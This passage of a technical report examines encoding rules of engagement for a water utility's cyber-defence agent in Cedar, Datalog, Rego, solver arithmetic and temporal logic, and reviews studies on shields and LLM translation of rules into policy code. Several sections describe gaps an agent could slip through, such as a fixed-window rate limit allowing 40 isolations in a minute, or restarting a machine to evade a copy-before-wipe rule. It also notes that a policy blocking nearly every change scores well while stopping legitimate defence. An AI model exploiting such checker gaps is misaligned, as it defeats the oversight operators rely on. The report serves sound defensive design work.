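This rule is a ban because it starts with `forbid`; a permission would start with `permit`. `principal` is whoever requests the action, and since no condition follows it, the ban covers everybody. REGARD's asterisk was supposed to do the same. The double equals sign means "is exactly", `in` means "belongs to", and the semicolon ends the rule.

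According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar allows an action if at least one permission matches and no ban does. REGARD is meant to work the same way, but in Cedar a ban can contain an exception. Adding `unless { resource == Server::"spare" }` before the ban's semicolon would exempt the plant engineer's spare control server.

Cedar skips any rule that causes an error, such as one that depends on a server's location when the inventory doesn't have it. If the skipped rule is a ban and a broad permission also matches, Cedar allows the action. Cedar's validator can catch such mistakes beforehand, as long as the requests follow the declared format.

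Datalog, an older language for querying databases, is better at following chains of dependence. These rules would protect the plant's control servers and every machine they rely on, such as the server that supplies the pumping schedule:

```
Protected(m) :- ControlServer(m).
Protected(m) :- Supplies(m, n), Protected(n).
Deny(a)      :- Isolates(a, m), Protected(m).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and the small letters stand for any machine or action. The first line marks every control server as protected. The second marks machine *m* as protected if it supplies something to a protected machine *n*. Because this rule can build on its own results, it follows chains of any length. The third blocks any action that isolates a protected machine. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique to find out whether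 an email draws on both secret data and an untrusted document. In that system, a language model can also draft the Datalog, which somebody then has to validate.

Rego, a third policy language, builds on Datalog and can do more elaborate calculations with the data it receives.

### R4 as arithmetic

Any of these languages can compare a number with 20, but for R4 somebody also has to specify what the number counts. Written for a *satisfiability solver*, a program that searches for values that meet a set of conditions, the rule is:

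```
(assert (<= (+ recent planned) 20))
```

`assert` introduces a condition that must hold. `<=` means "at most" and `+` adds, and both come before the values they apply to. `recent` is the number of workstations the agent has isolated in the past ten minutes, and `planned` is the number it now plans to isolate. If it has isolated 18 and plans to isolate three more, the sum is 21, so the solver reports that the condition can't hold and the checker blocks the plan.

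A solver becomes useful when limits interact, though a single sum doesn't need one. Suppose five workstations are infected, R4 leaves room for only two, and another rule requires every department to keep at least one workstation. The solver can search for two machines that satisfy both rules, or show that no such pair exists.

R4 applies to "any ten minutes", so `recent` has to mean the ten minutes before each new isolation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a simple limit that counts actions in fixed periods. With periods starting at 02:00 and 02:10, the agent could isolate 20 workstations at 02:09 and 20 more at 02:10. The office would lose 40 machines in about a minute without either period exceeding the limit. To enforce R4, the checker can store the times of the last 20 isolations and allow another only when the oldest is at least ten minutes old. It also needs a clock that the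 agent can't change.

R4 limits how fast the agent can disconnect workstations, but not how many it can disconnect in total. A second condition could require at least 300 workstations to stay connected at all times, which would stop the agent after it had disconnected 100. Checking this condition requires only an accurate list of the machines connected now, not a record of past actions.

### R5 in temporal logic

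Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "once" and "since" to ordinary logic. A simple example in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is □(¬COLLIDE), which means that the agent never collides with anything. R5 becomes:

```
□ ( wipe(m) → ◆ copied(m) )
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | Always, at every moment |
| wipe(m) | The agent is about to wipe machine *m* |
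| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be too |
| ◆ | Once, meaning now or at some earlier moment |
| copied(m) | The agent has just finished copying *m*'s memory |

The formula requires the agent to have copied a machine's memory at some point before wiping that machine. The variable *m* must refer to the same machine on both sides of the formula. Otherwise, copying the memory of the receptionist's computer would permit the agent to wipe the accountant's. Galletta's language has such variables, but basic temporal logic lacks them and would need a separate formula for every machine.

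Writing the formula out reveals a problem with the original sentence, because a copy from last March would satisfy it. A stricter version is:

```
□ ( wipe(m) → ( ¬alert(m) S copied(m) ) )
```

Here ¬ means "not" and S means "since", so the agent may wipe the machine only if there has been no new alert about it since the copy. The utility needs a similar rule for restarts, because restarting a machine also clears its memory. Otherwise the agent could restart the machine, copy the now useless memory and wipe the disk without breaking the rule on wiping.

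R5 sets what the agent must do before wiping a machine, but doesn't require it to wipe one. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) has separate operators for these two kinds of requirement. "Before" requires the earlier step only if the later one happens, while "Seq" requires both. Under "Seq", R5 would require the agent to wipe a machine.

Temporal logic can also express R1's requirement that the agent isolate an infected workstation "at once", which a check on planned actions doesn't cover. Galletta's language has an operator for "whenever this happens, that must follow within a set time", so the utility could require isolation within 60 seconds of an alert. The checker still couldn't make the agent act, but it could notify the duty manager that the deadline had passed. Galletta's compiler tracks which events the software can only observe and rejects any rule that tries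 to block one.

### Keeping the record accurate

R4 and R5 depend on an accurate record of past actions. Failed attempts should count for R4, because a command that appears to have failed may have worked. For R5, only a successful copy should count, since otherwise a failed copy would allow the wipe.

If the checker restarts and loses its record, R4 becomes looser because the count goes back to zero, while R5 becomes stricter because the checker has no copies on record and so blocks every wipe.

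Simultaneous requests can also push a total over its limit. In an example from Peng and Wu, a team has used 9 of its 10 credits for the day when two agents each request one more. Each request fits within the limit on its own, so the checker approves both and the team ends up at 11. The utility's agent could reach 21 isolated workstations in the same way. To prevent this, the checker has to count each isolation when it approves it, before checking the next request.

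Approvals can also go out of date. Suppose the agent asks at 01:50 to isolate the billing server, and the duty manager agrees at 02:05, not realising that the billing run has just started. Peng and Wu suggest either reserving whatever the approval depends on or checking the rules again when the answer arrives. A reservation would work for a budget, but the utility would be unlikely to postpone its billing run for a request that might be refused, so it should check the rules again and show the duty manager what has changed.

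### Comparing the languages

| Language | Best suited to | What someone has to add | Ease of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Who may do what to which machine | Counts and history | Close to English |
| Rego | The same, with more calculation | History | Needs a programmer |
| Datalog | Chains of dependence | Clock times and counts over a period | Short, but recursion takes practice |
| Arithmetic with a solver | Several limits that interact | History | Easy as a sum, awkward in the solver's notation |
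| Temporal logic | Order and deadlines | A link from each symbol to a real event | Compact, with unfamiliar symbols |

The languages overlap more than the table shows. R5 can also be written in Datalog as `Deny(a) :- Wipes(a, m), not Copied(m)`, which is easier to read than the formula with boxes and diamonds. But a programmer has to write the code that records each copy and decides when it expires. Galletta's compiler determines from the rule what the monitor must store, and he proved that the resulting monitor matches the rule's meaning. This removes the handwritten program between the rule and the decision, which was one of the places where REGARD's demonstration went wrong.

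Speed will seldom decide the choice. *Cedar* (2024) reports that its language was 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego on three example applications. However, the Datalog checker from Palumbo and colleagues typically took less than a millisecond in a customer-service test, which is fast enough for nearly any response that a person would otherwise have to approve. Looking up the history may take longer than applying the rule. The checker in *Agent Control Protocol* made a typical decision in under a microsecond and handled about 920,000 requests a second, but only 470 a second when its storage had a five-millisecond delay. Solver times are harder to predict, because a few more interacting limits can make the search much longer.

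Cedar for R1 to R3 and a small, well-tested counter for R4 would probably be enough for the utility. R5 is simple enough for Datalog. Temporal logic would become worth the effort if the utility had dozens of rules about order and deadlines.

### Limits inside defence agents

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) describes a solver that checks each action a learning defence agent proposes before it is executed. If the action would break a limit, the agent receives a penalty and has to propose another. A second check, after execution, covers limits that depend on the action's actual effects.

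The paper's best-known example of an expert's rule is to keep at least 20% of resources free so that hardware doesn't fail, but this rule appears only as an illustration. In the experiments, the first check limited the expected energy use of the attack detectors and required a minimum number of detectors for each device. The second check covered the energy actually used and the losses from reinstalling healthy devices. In simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices, the agent defeated the attackers in 99% of cases. The first check raised its score by between 17% and 70%, depending on the network and the attacker.

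The second check isn't a limit as rules of engagement define one, because the agent is penalised only after it has reinstalled the healthy device. The penalty just makes a repeat less likely. Dutta and colleagues also let the agent derive new limits from experience, such as leaving a certain connection alone because cutting it always causes heavy losses. This could uncover things an expert forgot to mention, but nobody has signed off on such a rule, so it should go to the process owner as a proposal.

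*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the *shield*, a filter on the agent's choices built from a temporal-logic rule. The shield blocks actions that break the rule now and actions that would make a later violation unavoidable, so it needs at least an approximate model of what each action leads to.

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, built a shield for a simulated network of five machines. It had two rules: the database and its backup must never both be in trouble (compromised or destroyed), and at least three machines must stay in operation. If the agent has isolated two machines and the attacker controls one of the other three, both rules still hold, but the attacker can break the second in one move by destroying that machine. The shield therefore has to stop the agent from reaching this position. The attacker could force a violation from 26,270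 of the 50,000 situations in the model where no rule had yet been broken, and a checker that looked only at the next action would not flag any of them.

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. The full model of five machines has 150,000 states, and each extra machine multiplies that by five, so ten machines would need about 470 million. The model also assumes that the defender always knows the true state of every machine, but no real detector can provide that information. Hsain and Almuhammadi use the shield to compare network designs before anyone builds them, for which a small, idealised model is more acceptable.

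Whole-plan checks are also used for agents that use language models. In *CyberLLM* (2026), a design for defending cars, a fixed playbook sets the main steps and a language model may suggest extra ones. A guard applies fixed checks to every step before execution, and a separate judge can make the result stricter but not looser. The guard also checks the whole plan for unsafe combinations and sequences.

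### Behaviour trees

A *behaviour tree* arranges an agent's possible actions and tests in a branching diagram. Each item returns a status of succeeded, failed or still running, and three kinds of junction determine what happens next. A *sequence* runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A *fallback* runs its branches in order until one succeeds. A *parallel* junction runs several branches at once.

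In a behaviour tree, R5 would naturally be a sequence: copy the memory, then wipe the disk. If the copy fails, the agent does not wipe the disk. But the sequence governs only its own branch, and another branch could still wipe a disk without copying the memory first. A behaviour tree is therefore readable as a plan but a poor substitute for a ban.

Earlier studies used these trees to choose the defence agent's own actions. The agent in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (2024) switches between defence strategies when the attacker's behaviour changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) adds a monitor for situations unlike those the agent trained on. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) uses a similar tree with safety monitoring.

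*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, October 2026) uses a behavior tree to reward a simulated attacker for first flooding at least three machines with traffic, then breaking into the company's servers, then disrupting the most important one. The tree places no limit on the defence agent. The attacker learned to keep that server disrupted 63% of the time against a leading defence agent that the original attackers had never beaten. After the researchers retrained the defender against this new attacker, the figure fell to zero. Potteiger and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that an expert had to design the tree by hand.

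### Weights instead of limits

Everything so far has been a *hard rule*, which the agent may not break whatever it would gain. The alternative is a weight, which sets how much something matters compared with the agent's other goals. The standard scoring of CAGE 2, a simulated network that many researchers use to train defence agents, uses weights. The agent loses 1 point for restoring a machine, because this interrupts service, and 10 points for letting the attacker disrupt one. An agent trained on this score will restore a machine whenever it expects the benefit to exceed the 1-point penalty.

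Changing such priorities normally means training the agent again. In October 2026, a group at the software company Kitware published a way to avoid that. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, mix the trained agent's choices with those of a second policy, which favours confidentiality, integrity or availability:

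π(*a* | *o*) = (1 − α) × π_RL(*a* | *o*) + α × π_align(*a* | *o*)

Here π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* after observing *o*, and π_RL and π_align are that probability under the trained policy and the second policy. The weight α runs from 0, where the agent follows only the trained policy, to 1, where it follows only the second. If the trained policy would restore the database server 2% of the time, the second would restore it 40% of the time, and α is 0.5, the agent restores it 21% of the time.

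They also tried an adaptive version, which sets α to 1 when the agent observes damage to a server that matters for the chosen priority and otherwise leaves it at 0.

The tests used versions of CAGE 2 with 16, 31, 46 and 61 machines, of which 3, 6, 9 and 12 were critical servers. Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately left those servers out of the original score, so the trained agent had no reason to protect them. These are the results for 16 machines, with confidentiality as the priority and an attacker that wandered through the network looking for critical servers:

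| Agent | Steps that served the priority | Damage to critical servers (lower is better) | Original score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0% | 0.61 | −3,199 |
| Trained policy alone | 0% | 0.61 | −588 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 53% | 0.29 | −991 |
| Second policy alone, α = 1 | 100% | 0.27 | −3,648 |
| Adaptive | 52% | 0.28 | −970 |
| Retrained with a large bonus for the priority | 90% | 0.27 | −723 |

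Mixing halved the damage to the critical servers but left the rest of the network moderately worse off. Raising α to 1 protected the servers almost no better and gave a worse original score than doing nothing. The adaptive version was barely better than a fixed half-and-half mix.

Retraining gave the best balance on this small network but worked less well on larger ones. With availability as the priority, the share of the retrained agent's steps that served it fell from 89% on 16 machines to 6% on 46. The adaptive agent stayed at about 51–52% at all four network sizes. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that the adaptive agent offers a balanced and practical solution, but their figures for the availability priority on 46 machines don't fit that conclusion well. There the agent protected the critical servers largely by neglecting everything else. It kept damage to those servers down to 0.08,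 but its original score was −11,206, compared with −8,343 for an agent that only watched.

A weight can't guarantee that the agent never takes a given action. Suppose that in some situation the trained policy would isolate a control server 30% of the time and the second policy never would. With α at 0.99, the agent still isolates the server 0.3% of the time. Over 500 such decisions, the chance of at least one isolation is about 78%. Even with α at 1, isolation remains possible, because the formula for the second policy gives every action some probability above zero. The adaptive switch also reacts one step after the damage. That delay may be acceptable for a database that the agent can restore, but not for chlorine dosing.

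A hard rule has the opposite fault, because it allows no exceptions. R4 stops the agent at the twentieth workstation even if the ransomware is real and the twenty-first holds the only copy of something important. R2 protects a control server's connection even if an intruder is using it to change the dosing. The plant engineer accepted that risk in advance, but the checker still enforces the rule when the facts turn out differently. Obeying the rules also doesn't guarantee a good defence. In the shield experiments by Hsain and Almuhammadi, the agent kept both rules in every network, yet the average share of healthy machines ranged from 23% to 81%.

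The two methods work together if the hard rules are applied last. The agent mixes its policies, the checker removes every forbidden action, and the agent chooses among the remaining actions according to their weights. The shielded agents already learn in roughly this way, choosing only among permitted actions. At the utility, all five rules would stay hard. If ransomware reached 60 workstations at once, R4 would limit the agent to 20 in the first ten minutes, and the weights could decide which 20.

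## Translating written rules with language models

A programmer could write the water utility's five rules in a policy language in an afternoon, but may never finish a longer rulebook. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a written safety policy of 88 rules for AI agents that handle medical records. Another research group had turned only 23 of those rules into code by hand. Few people can write policy languages, and each additional person between the expert and the code can misunderstand the rule. A language model can draft formal rules for hundreds of sentences in minutes, and redraft them whenever an expert changes the wording.

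Nobody seems to have measured how often language models mistranslate rules of engagement for defence agents. The published measurements cover access-control rules such as "patients can view their upcoming appointments".

### One prompt or a fixed form

The simplest method is to paste the rule into a prompt and ask for code. Given R3, which lets the agent isolate a server outside the plant only when the duty manager confirms, a model might return this in the policy language Rego:

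```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "isolate"
  input.target.group == "other-servers"
}
```

The first line sets the default to deny, and the block below it permits the agent to isolate any server outside the plant. The code compiles and looks a lot like R3, but it leaves out the duty manager.

The alternative is to have the model fill in a form, much like REGARD's template, and leave the code to ordinary software. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, built such a system and called it NGAC-IR. For each sentence, the model records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. In simplified notation, R3 would become:

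```
kind:       permission
who:        defence agent
action:     isolate
target:     other servers
condition:  duty manager has confirmed
```

A grammar restricts what the model can write, so the model can't omit a required field from the form or name a file as the user. A compiler with no language model then turns the form into a policy graph for Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The same form always produces the same graph, and each rule keeps the identifier of its source sentence.

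Without the grammar, 32 of 714 outputs (4.5%) didn't compile. Adding it made every output compile but didn't improve accuracy. A grammar can't detect a missing condition, because many rules have none, so the condition field has to be optional.

The form itself improved accuracy. The same model got 10.5% of the sentences wrong when it wrote the rules directly and 4.3% when it used the form. One plausible reason is that an empty field labelled "condition" prompts the model to look for a condition.

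NGAC-IR's form has no field for quantities, so it can't record R4's limit of 20 workstations in ten minutes. *Brain API* (2026) describes an even narrower form, in which a rule can only compare a field with a fixed value. That form could express less than a quarter of the example policies published for Cedar, many of which compare one thing's attributes with another's.

### Four ways to get a rule wrong

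Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, compared a single prompt with a longer process for writing Rego. They describe four kinds of error that a compiler doesn't catch. At the utility, these might look like this:

| Error | What the expert said | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ban | Never isolate a control server | Sets default deny but contains no ban |
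| Dropped condition | Isolate other servers only when the duty manager confirms | Lets the agent isolate them at any time |
| Role instead of a person | Tonight's duty manager may confirm | Accepts confirmation from any manager |
| No default | Isolate infected workstations | Returns no answer for any other action, which the calling program may treat as permission |

When code is missing a ban, default deny still blocks the action until somebody adds a broad permission, which is when a ban like R2 is needed. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's claim that such code "enforces nothing" is therefore too strong.

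Their longer process first splits the text into single rules. A model extracts six parts from each rule (decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose), and software compares these with a list of permitted names. The model then writes the final Rego code, a step which NGAC-IR does not leave to a model. A compiler and a style checker send any errors back to the model for up to three rounds of repair. The system then generates tests and runs them.

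The study used 372 statements from ACRE, a collection of access-control sentences. The longer process produced fully correct code for 50.3% of them, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Much of the gap arises because the single prompt returned code for only 77 statements. The study counted the other 295 as failures without asking again, although most people would have asked again. On the 77 statements for which the single prompt returned code, the longer process got 90.9% right and the single prompt 74.0%.

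The longer process also rejected 166 of the 372 statements because it couldn't find a clear subject, action or resource, even though the researchers had chosen only statements in which annotators had marked all three. A rejection is safer than a wrong rule, since the administrator learns that something is missing.

The score depends heavily on whether rejected statements are counted. The earlier *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) reported results only for accepted statements, of which 95.3% compiled, 82.2% passed tests of what they should allow, and 98.9% passed tests of what they should refuse. If the later study had also left out rejections, its score would have been about 91% instead of 50.3%.

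"Fully correct" means that the code compiled and passed the style check and the tests. The system writes those tests from the same six parts it uses to write the rule. If the model omits the duty manager when it extracts the parts, the condition will probably be missing from both the rule and the tests, and the rule will pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure doesn't show that the code means the same as the sentence, and they plan to generate the tests separately from the rules.

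They also claim that their safety checks reduced the failures "to zero on the evaluated dataset". Their own figures for the 77 shared statements don't support this:

| Property | Statements | Single prompt | Longer process |
|---|---|---|---|
| An active ban where the statement forbids something | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 7 (87.5%) |
| A condition for phrases like "their own records" | 5 | 2 (40%) | 5 (100%) |
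| A condition for words like "pending" | 9 | 5 (55.6%) | 9 (100%) |
| A correct default | 77 | 77 (100%) | 75 (97.4%) |

The longer process eliminated only the two kinds of missing condition. It still omitted one ban in eight, and it got two defaults wrong, whereas the single prompt got none wrong.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. One safety check searches the statement for phrases like "their own records" and sends the code back if it has no condition about the owner. The evaluation looks for the same kind of condition, so a high score is almost guaranteed, whether or not the condition is right. The samples are also tiny. A process that failed on 28% of statements with words like "pending" would still have about a 5% chance of getting nine out of nine.

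### Faithfulness and exact match

Researchers have usually scored translations by exact match, which counts a rule as correct only if it matches an annotator's version after minor naming differences are removed. Even then, a rule can count as wrong because the system wrote `appointment_details` where the annotator wrote `appointment_detail`. *Faithfulness* is whether a formal rule has the same meaning as its source sentence, however it is worded.

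Exact match and faithfulness can rank systems in opposite orders, because exact match partly measures how well a system copies an annotator's habits. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Text2NGAC*, reported that an earlier system exactly matched the annotations on 97.3–99.6% of sentences. Members of the same group compared that system's rules with the original sentences and judged 90.2% faithful. NGAC-IR exactly matched the annotations on 44.5% of sentences but was faithful on 95.7%.

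The 714 sentences came from public requirements documents for a health-record system, a university's course registration and a conference-management system. With help from a language model, Habib and colleagues marked the outputs of all the systems being compared, in shuffled order and with the systems' names removed. This guards against favouritism, but the developers wrote the marking guide themselves and marked the outputs only once.

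Errors were found in 31 of NGAC-IR's outputs. In 18, the model recorded only that one thing belongs to another, and so lost a permission or duty. Seven had the wrong trigger for an automatic response, four left out a condition, one named the wrong object, and one came from an empty sentence.

Another 133 outputs counted as faithful despite a minor problem, such as a name that was too general or a missing detail. Such a problem may not be minor for a defence agent, because if an expert says "office workstations" and the rule covers "office machines", the agent may be free to isolate the billing server. The share of outputs with no problem was 77.0%, which is probably the better figure for the utility to plan with.

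Accuracy also depends on how people phrase their rules. Habib and colleagues tested this on the earlier system by having a model reword sentences without changing their meaning. Accuracy fell by 14–19 percentage points when a single model did the extraction, even when synonyms counted as correct. The full system lost about 8 points on one document, but with only 38 sentences, the true drop could be between zero and about 20 points. The plant engineer won't write like a requirements document, so the utility should test a translator on its own experts' sentences.

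### Why the two scores can't be compared

It would be wrong to conclude from 95.7% and 50.3% that NGAC-IR is nearly twice as good as the Rego system.

| | Rego study | NGAC-IR study |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 372 statements from ACRE | 714 sentences, about half of them from ACRE |
| Meaning of "correct" | Compiles and passes the style check and generated tests | Has no serious error when the developers compare it with the sentence |
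| Rejected statements | 166, counted as failures | None |
| Conditions | The code has to test them | The form only has to name them |
| Model | Claude | Qwen3.8-27B |

No simple correction would convert the Rego study's score into the NGAC-IR study's, because the same rule could pass in one study and fail in the other. A rule with a badly named resource might fail in the Rego study but count as faithful in the NGAC-IR study. A rule with a dropped condition might pass the Rego study's tests, if they dropped the condition too, but count as an error in the NGAC-IR study.

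Comparisons within each study are more useful, because both methods used the same model on the same sentences. On the 77 shared statements, the longer process reduced failures from 26.0% to 9.1%. NGAC-IR's form reduced errors from 10.5% to 4.3%. These results are reasonable evidence for splitting a rule into parts before writing code. However, the Rego process also had rounds of repair, which must account for some of its advantage.

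### Writing the rules back into English

The earlier system, Text2NGAC, ran five tests on its finished policy graph. Every sentence had to appear in the graph, links had to join the right kinds of things, no rule could both allow and deny the same access, every automatic response needed a trigger, and no rule could appear twice. Habib and colleagues planted 918 structural faults, such as deleted or reversed links, and the tests caught 99.7% of them.

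They also planted 120 errors in which a permission covered more than its sentence did, such as a patient's whole record instead of the patient's identification number. The tests caught 11 of these (9.2%). The record and the number are both real resources, and a permission to read either is well formed, so the graph is valid either way. Finding the error requires comparing the permission with its sentence, which none of the five tests does.

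NGAC-IR makes that comparison by back-translation:

1. A fixed template turns each formal rule back into an English sentence. If the translation of R3 had lost its condition, this would be "The defence agent may isolate other servers."
2. A separate call to a language model compares the new sentence with the original and with the two sentences before it. The model judges whether the original states this rule, and whether the resource is the same, broader, narrower or different.
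3. If they don't match, the system sends the rule to a person, with a one-line reason.

Translating a rule back into English can't work when the first translation has lost the whole rule, because there is nothing left to translate. Five simple checks that don't use a language model help with such cases. One flags a sentence that contains a word like "may" or "must" but produced no permission, ban or duty.

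Back-translation caught 109 of the 120 overly broad permissions and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the correct ones. On NGAC-IR's real output, the model and the simple checks together flagged 75 of the 714 sentences (10.5%) for a person to review. Those 75 included 26 of the 31 errors, so about one in three flagged sentences contained a serious mistake. Adding a second model from a different family caught one more error.

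The system caught 94.6% of planted errors, which were of six kinds, and 84% of real ones. For each wrong resource, actor, action or response they planted, the researchers chose a name that shared no word with the right one, which makes a mismatch easy to see. The real errors the system missed stayed close to the wording of the sentence. Three had lost a condition, one named the wrong object, and one came from a list item whose permission was stated in an earlier sentence.

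NGAC-IR had dropped a condition in only four sentences, so the check missed three of these four errors. This may be because the question put to the model is mainly about the resource. "The defence agent may isolate other servers" has the right action and machines, and a model could easily accept it as a match for R3. Habib and colleagues conclude that the system needs a further check that compares conditions and names with the sentence.

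### What five missed errors mean for 200 rules

Suppose an organisation has 200 one-sentence rules. Assume that NGAC-IR's error rates apply to them, that errors occur independently, and that the reviewer corrects every error in a flagged rule.

| | In 714 sentences | Expected in 200 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 75 | 21 |
| Serious errors | 31 | 8.7 |
| Serious errors in flagged rules | 26 | 7.3 |
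| Serious errors missed | 5 | 1.4 |
| Minor problems missed | 109 | 31 |

The chance that at least one serious error remains is 1 − (1 − 5/714)²⁰⁰, or about 75%. This estimate extrapolates from only five cases, and a 95% confidence interval for the expected number of missed errors runs from about 0.5 to 3.3.

Most of these assumptions are probably too optimistic for rules of engagement. In the NGAC-IR study, only 98 of 715 permissions had a condition, and three lost conditions went unnoticed, or roughly 3 for every 100 conditional rules. At that rate, if all 200 rules had conditions, about six might lose them without anyone noticing. This estimate is rough because some of the lost conditions may have belonged to bans or duties rather than permissions.

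The effect of a lost condition depends on the kind of rule. If R3 lost its condition, the agent could isolate the billing server without asking anyone. If a ban on isolating the billing server during the billing run lost its condition, the agent could never isolate the server, even with an intruder on it.

### Checking the whole rulebook

Back-translation starts from existing formal rules, so it is better at finding distorted rules than missing ones. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend two checks for their Datalog system, first released in February 2026. A coverage check tests whether each written requirement has at least one formal rule, and a faithfulness check tests whether the written text justifies each formal rule. They state that translation by a language model carries no formal guarantee and don't report how often it goes wrong.

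Palumbo and colleagues' own experiments have a coverage gap. The written policies for two customer-service tests say that the agent may make only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog versions have no such rule. In the airline test, even with the Datalog policy enforced, the agents made several calls at once in 34.0% of the turns in which they used tools. The researchers disclose the gap but don't say whether it was deliberate; a coverage check would have required someone to decide whether to leave the rule out.

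Mondl and colleagues use two critics to check Cedar policies as a language model writes them. One is ordinary software that looks for syntax errors, undefined names, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect. The other is a language model that assesses whether the policy matches the written instructions. Both send feedback to the model that wrote the policy, which then revises it.

To test the result, they replayed recorded runs of medical-record agents and counted how many the new policy would have blocked. On ordinary tasks, it blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. A policy with the single rule "block every change" would have scored higher, yet they present this as a strong result. Some of the blocks may well be right, since the written policy requires confirmation before any change. But the test didn't measure whether agents could still do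 their jobs or whether the rules were faithful to the written policy. Mondl and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch the protection off. At the utility, a policy that blocked every isolation would also score very well on this measure, but it would prevent the defence from isolating infected machines during a ransomware outbreak.

A better standard would count wrong refusals as well as wrong permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper from May 2026, proposes a standard called "mutual entailment", under which the formal policy should allow everything the written text permits and block everything it forbids, in every situation the system can reach.

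No program can directly check whether a policy matches its written rules, because English is ambiguous and somebody or something has to interpret it. The paper divides the difficulty into three open problems. The first is to tie words like "sensitive" to things a computer can identify. The utility's experts did some of this when they agreed on what "infected" and "control server" mean. The second is to find restricted forms of text and policy that make the comparison more reliable, which is a good reason to use templates. The third, and probably the hardest, is to build translators with a known limit on how far the policy can differ from the text. None of the systems in these studies has such a limit.

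Researchers can measure agreement on every decision if they start from a formal policy and work backwards to an English description. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) generated 200 Cedar policies and had a language model describe each one in English. Their system then had to recover the policy from the description, and a solver compared the result with the original for every possible request. The two policies matched on every request in 89.0% of cases, against 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

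AutoCedar breaks the text into small requirements, and a person or another model approves the formal version of each. From these it calculates what the policy must and must not allow, and a solver checks the final policy against both limits. Even so, 19 of the 197 policies it completed passed every check but differed from the original. Because the solver had confirmed that they matched the approved requirements, the requirements themselves must have been wrong or incomplete. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician says that "band members" may download her album. If the approved vocabulary defines a band member as anyone with that job title, members of every other band can download it too, and no later check will find the mistake.

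### What carries over to cyber defence

Models should make the same kinds of error with cyber defence rules, because the errors come from reading English. A model that can drop "after registration closes" can also drop "when the duty manager confirms". R2 and R3 also have much the same structure as access-control rules, with an agent, an action, a group of machines and perhaps a condition. Using a form and comparing each rule with its sentence therefore seem as well justified in cyber defence as in a hospital.

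The error rates are unlikely to carry over to rules of engagement. Bans are central to those rules but rare in the test material. Only 23 of the 725 sentences annotated for Text2NGAC were prohibitions, and the Rego study's result for denials comes from eight statements. NGAC-IR's form cannot express rules about amounts and order, such as R4 and R5, and a single-request test would not examine them.

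A condition can also be lost after a rule has been translated correctly. NIST's software for enforcing NGAC policies can't check conditions, so NGAC-IR's ordinary export grants conditional permissions whether or not their conditions are met. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter export that omits those permissions and lists them for another program to handle. With the ordinary export, R3 would let the agent isolate any server outside the plant without confirmation, even though the form had recorded the condition correctly.

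Secrecy also matters more in cyber defence, because an attacker who obtained a complete set of rules could learn which servers the agent will never isolate and how many workstations it can disconnect before it has to stop. An organisation may not want to send those rules to an outside company's model. NGAC-IR ran on one local server with two consumer graphics cards and processed all 714 sentences in about 20 minutes, so a utility could translate its rules on its own premises.

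The utility could reasonably let a model fill in forms for rules like R2 and R3, with the experts' agreed definitions in the prompt. A programmer should write R4 and R5 by hand. There are only 200 rules, so somebody can compare each one with the sentence it came from. That person can use the flags from back-translation to decide which rules to read first, but should read every rule with a condition early, whether or not it was flagged.

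## Checking that the formal rules say what the experts meant

Suppose the programmer who writes R4 for the water utility types 200 where the head of customer service said 20. The rule compiles, and the agent is now allowed to disconnect half the office in ten minutes. The mistake even makes the rules more consistent, because R1 and R4 now conflict at the 201st infected workstation instead of the 21st.

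A program can check from the rules alone whether they are consistent, but not whether they are what the experts wanted. Back-translation by a language model compares the formal rule with the expert's sentence, but that sentence may not be exactly what the expert meant. The common remedy is to show the expert the formal rule and ask whether it is right. Researchers have tested this on people, mostly with rules for robots, and found that it works badly.

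### Asking people to read the rules

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic with comparisons of measurements and time limits. Each participant saw a map and a set of rules, and had to decide whether every route that obeyed the rules would win the game, some route could obey them and still lose, or no route could obey them. The utility's experts face much the same question when they ask whether every action their rules allow is acceptable.

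Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognised valid rules, but they also usually accepted rules that let their team lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they had found one way to win. A reviewer of a defence agent's rules could easily make the same mistake by approving a permission after thinking of one sensible action it allows.

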